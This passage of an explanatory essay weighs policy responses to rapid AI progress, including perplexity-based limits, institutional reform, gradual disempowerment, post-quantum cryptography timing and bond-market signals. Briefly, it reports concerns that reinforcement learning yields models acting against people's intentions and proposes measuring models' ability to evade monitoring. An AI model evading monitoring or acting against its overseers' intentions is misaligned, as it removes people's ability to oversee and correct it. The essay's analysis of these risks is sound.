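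Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's perplexity look worse without making the model any weaker. As a comic example, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Davidmanheim adds that companies' figures aren't directly comparable even if every company reports honestly. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic cuts each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which spreads the same uncertainty over more tokens and lowers the perplexity of each.

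The third objection is the most worrying. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faults in some of its thousands of training environments contributed to recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous even if it slowed progress.

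Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to what planners need to know, though a rule based on several measures is less simple than a rule based on one. They would still miss an ability that nobody had thought to test, and Pachocki concedes that his own measure may too.

Governments and the public would also have to see the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. But when METR assessed Anthropic in October, the company removed much of the evidence from the public version because it "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the details that would best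 show outsiders how close AI is to automating its own development may also be the most useful to competitors.

### Institutions that set the pace

A planner who expects compounding change, but no point beyond which prediction fails, will worry less about the exact threshold. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organization built around this outlook. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Two of them had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention.

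Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new ability and its effects on society. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down. Others take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing professions and rules. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously.

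Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. An enthusiast may expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and a skeptic may answer that clinical trials take years. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery would shorten the wait only from twelve years to eight. They think the skeptic is correct but should also ask whether people can make testing faster without making it less safe, for example by doing more of it in computer simulations.

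Their plan is to reform institutions and make society better able to withstand attacks, accidents and sudden changes. They treat alignment as only one defense among many. This has an advantage over plans that depend on a few companies showing restraint, because better defenses against cyberattacks or pandemics are useful no matter who builds the AI, and even if no singularity happens.

The weakness in this argument is that obstacles don't slow every use of AI equally. A criminal gang can use AI without the regulatory approval a hospital needs. Companies can also use it for their own research long before hospitals or schools adopt it. Harmful uses and the self-improvement loop might therefore advance quickly while beneficial uses are still awaiting approval. Kapoor and colleagues do test for recursive self-improvement, and they plan to repeat their tests of open-ended research as models improve.

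### When gradual change is still dangerous

It is tempting to infer that if change is gradual, people will have time to deal with it. But "gradual" only means that there is no sudden jump. If an institution takes a time L to respond and the thing it is responding to doubles every d, then by the time the response takes effect, the thing will have grown by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Suppose a regulator takes three years to write a rule, and the relevant ability grows along a smooth curve during that time. If the ability doubles every two years, it will be 2.8 times as great when the rule comes into force, and the rule may still make sense. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon recently has, it will be about a thousand times as great.

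Change that is slow enough to follow can also end badly. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. As AI takes over these roles, that need weakens, and so does one of the main reasons these systems serve human interests.

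Each step can look reasonable on its own. A company that replaces its accountants with AI saves money, and one that refuses may lose customers to a competitor. A ministry that relies on AI advice may make better decisions. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another across systems, since companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence politics and the media. If people lost 3% of their remaining influence every year, they would have about 40% left after 30 years, and less power to reverse the process than when it began.

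One objection is that people could vote to tax the machines and share the proceeds. Retired people, for example, do little paid work but have a lot of political influence. But retirees live in countries run and defended by workers, many of whom expect to retire themselves. A country where hardly anyone's work was needed would be unprecedented.

Oil-rich countries are a better comparison, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many citizens. Many of them are autocracies. Norway is an exception, but it was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields there in 1969. This suggests that even someone who expects only gradual change should want people's political rights secured before governments stop needing their work.

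### Planning without knowing what will happen

Planning for a superhuman mind can make sense even if nobody can foresee what it will do. Bostrom objected in 1998 that such unpredictability would leave people with no reason to steer at all, but a plan usually depends on outcomes, not on the separate actions that lead to them. Someone who expects to lose to a chess grandmaster can decide not to bet on the game without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play.

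Some plans don't require a confident forecast of the outcome. Suppose a government can permanently hand control of its power grid to an AI system. The country gains 10 units of benefit if the system is trustworthy and loses 20 if it isn't. The government thinks both are equally likely, so handing over control now has an expected loss of 5 units. Suppose it instead spends a year on tests that would show which kind of system it has, and the country loses 2 units from the delay either way. The country then gains 8 units if the system is trustworthy and loses 2 if the government has to reject it, for an expected gain of 3.

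The calculation depends on the tests revealing something. If nobody learned anything during the year of waiting, the delay would just lose 2 units. For the same reason, a pause in AI development needs a research program, and a planner who expects a horizon should do the learning before reaching it.

### The move to new encryption standards

Governments had to make a long-term plan of this kind for encryption. Much of the internet's security relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve, such as finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve the most widely used ones. Nobody could build such a machine, but the American standards agency, NIST, began looking for replacement methods in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024.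 This "post-quantum" cryptography runs on ordinary computers. The US government aimed to complete most of its move to it by 2035.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca suggested a simple rule for timing such a move. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years the move will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. People are already late if

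x + y > z

How long data must stay secret matters because an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later. If medical records must stay secret for 10 years and a hospital needs 8 years to change its systems, it should start at least 18 years before the first quantum computer that can break its current encryption.

Planners mostly estimated z from expected progress in quantum computing. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are mathematical and "have always existed", so exploiting them doesn't require a better quantum computer. The post-quantum standards use different mathematics and are not affected. Both companies moved the deadline for their own switch to these standards from "several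 years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems switching earlier.

OpenAI and Anthropic said there was no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption was imminent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December three federal agencies also saw no immediate and widespread threat, but a separate notice from one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat".

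A planner who thinks in terms of compounding change would treat this as a schedule that was too slow. People noticed and moved the deadline, and there has been no disaster so far. The planner would now estimate progress in AI mathematics as well as in quantum computing, and leave a bigger margin.

A planner who expects a prediction horizon would stop estimating z. Instead of choosing a date, they might assume some chance each year that somebody breaks the old system by a method nobody has thought of yet. The table uses 3% a year as an example and shows the chance that a break comes while it can still do harm.

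| What needs protection | If the move takes 8 years | If the move takes 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures, which matter only while people use the old system | 22% | 3% |
| Messages that must stay secret for 10 years | 42% | 28% |

The second row is for a message sent on the last day before the move is complete. Moving quickly removes most of the danger to signatures, but much less of the danger to long-lived secrets. An organization that expects surprises should therefore move those secrets first, delete records it doesn't need, and build systems that make it easy to replace one cryptographic method with another. NIST took a similar precaution in 2025, when it chose a backup based on different mathematics for its main post-quantum encryption method.

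The two planners would do many of the same things. They would differ most when progress is slow. The one planning for compounding change can reasonably relax if quantum computers fall behind schedule. The one planning for a mind beyond human prediction can't, because slow progress by one route is not evidence about routes that nobody has found.

The episode is only an illustration and doesn't settle which planner has the better view of the singularity. Cryptographers had always known that someone might find a shortcut through these problems, since nobody had proved that they were hard. The surprise was the timing. People already had the concepts to understand the event, and it could have happened without a superhuman mind. It also doesn't show that preparing for one danger usually protects against others. A replacement was ready because physicists had spent decades worrying about quantum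 computers, and a weakness in the new standards would leave fewer alternatives. The companies named no algorithm, so most organizations can't tell which of their systems to fix first. According to The Rupture Brief, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and fell back the same day, and the statement left unclear whether the mathematics behind bitcoin's signatures was affected.

### Pensions and bonds

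A 30-year bond sold in December 2026 matures in 2056, eleven years after Kurzweil's date for the singularity. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that the interest rates on such bonds show whether investors expect AI to transform the world soon.

Their reasoning starts with a standard formula for the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation:

r = ρ + θg + h

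Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is how fast they expect their consumption to grow, θ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead by then. It then takes a higher interest rate to persuade them to save, so both hopes and fears about AI should push rates up.

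With ρ at 1%, θ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Raising expected growth to 20% increases the rate to 21%. Keeping growth at 2% but adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction increases it to 8%. Actual long-term real rates were far below these two higher figures, and Chow and his co-authors concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next few decades.

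The argument fits some definitions of the singularity much better than others. It works well for explosive growth and for extinction, though a high rate wouldn't by itself show which of the two investors had in mind. But Vinge's singularity is about losing the ability to foresee events, and people who are unsure about their future income tend to save more as a precaution. In the standard model, this subtracts

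½θ²σ²

from the interest rate, where σ is the uncertainty about yearly growth. With θ at 1, raising σ from 2% to 20% lowers the rate by about two percentage points. Someone who expected a prediction horizon but no particular boom or disaster might therefore accept a lower rate than usual.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates on American bonds typically fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. They attribute this to lower expected growth or a smaller perceived chance of extreme outcomes, and they found little sign that uncertainty about growth was the cause. Also in 2025, Caleb Maresca suggested that people might compete to own capital before AI arrives if their wealth at that moment would decide their share of AI's earnings. In his model, this competition raises one-year interest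 rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it.

Low rates are therefore evidence that investors with a lot of money don't expect explosive growth soon, but they don't show that those investors are right. Most forecasters underestimated AI's progress in 2025 and 2026, and bond traders may have too. People who disagree with the market can't easily correct it. Someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend the money now, but banks limit how much they lend, and the debt remains if the forecast is wrong.

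Pension managers need a plan that works whether or not the market is right. To pay $1 million in 30 years, a fund needs about $550,000 today if it earns 2% a year, but only about $230,000 if it earns 5%. If rates rose from 2% to 5% overnight, a bond that pays only at the end of 30 years would lose 58% of its value. A fund that holds such bonds to cover payments due on the same date could still make those payments, but a fund that had bought the bonds for other reasons and needed cash early could be ruined.

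Explosive growth would create a different problem for pensioners. If incomes grew 20% a year for 30 years, they would rise about 240-fold, and someone whose pension only kept up with prices would be very poor compared with everyone else. Linking pensions to average income would prevent this and would cost little extra if growth stayed ordinary.

For most people, the decision is whether to keep saving at all. A 40-year-old who stops, expecting the singularity to make money irrelevant, gets to spend somewhat more if that prediction is right. But if money still matters, whether or not the singularity arrives, the same person reaches old age with no savings and little time to make up for it.
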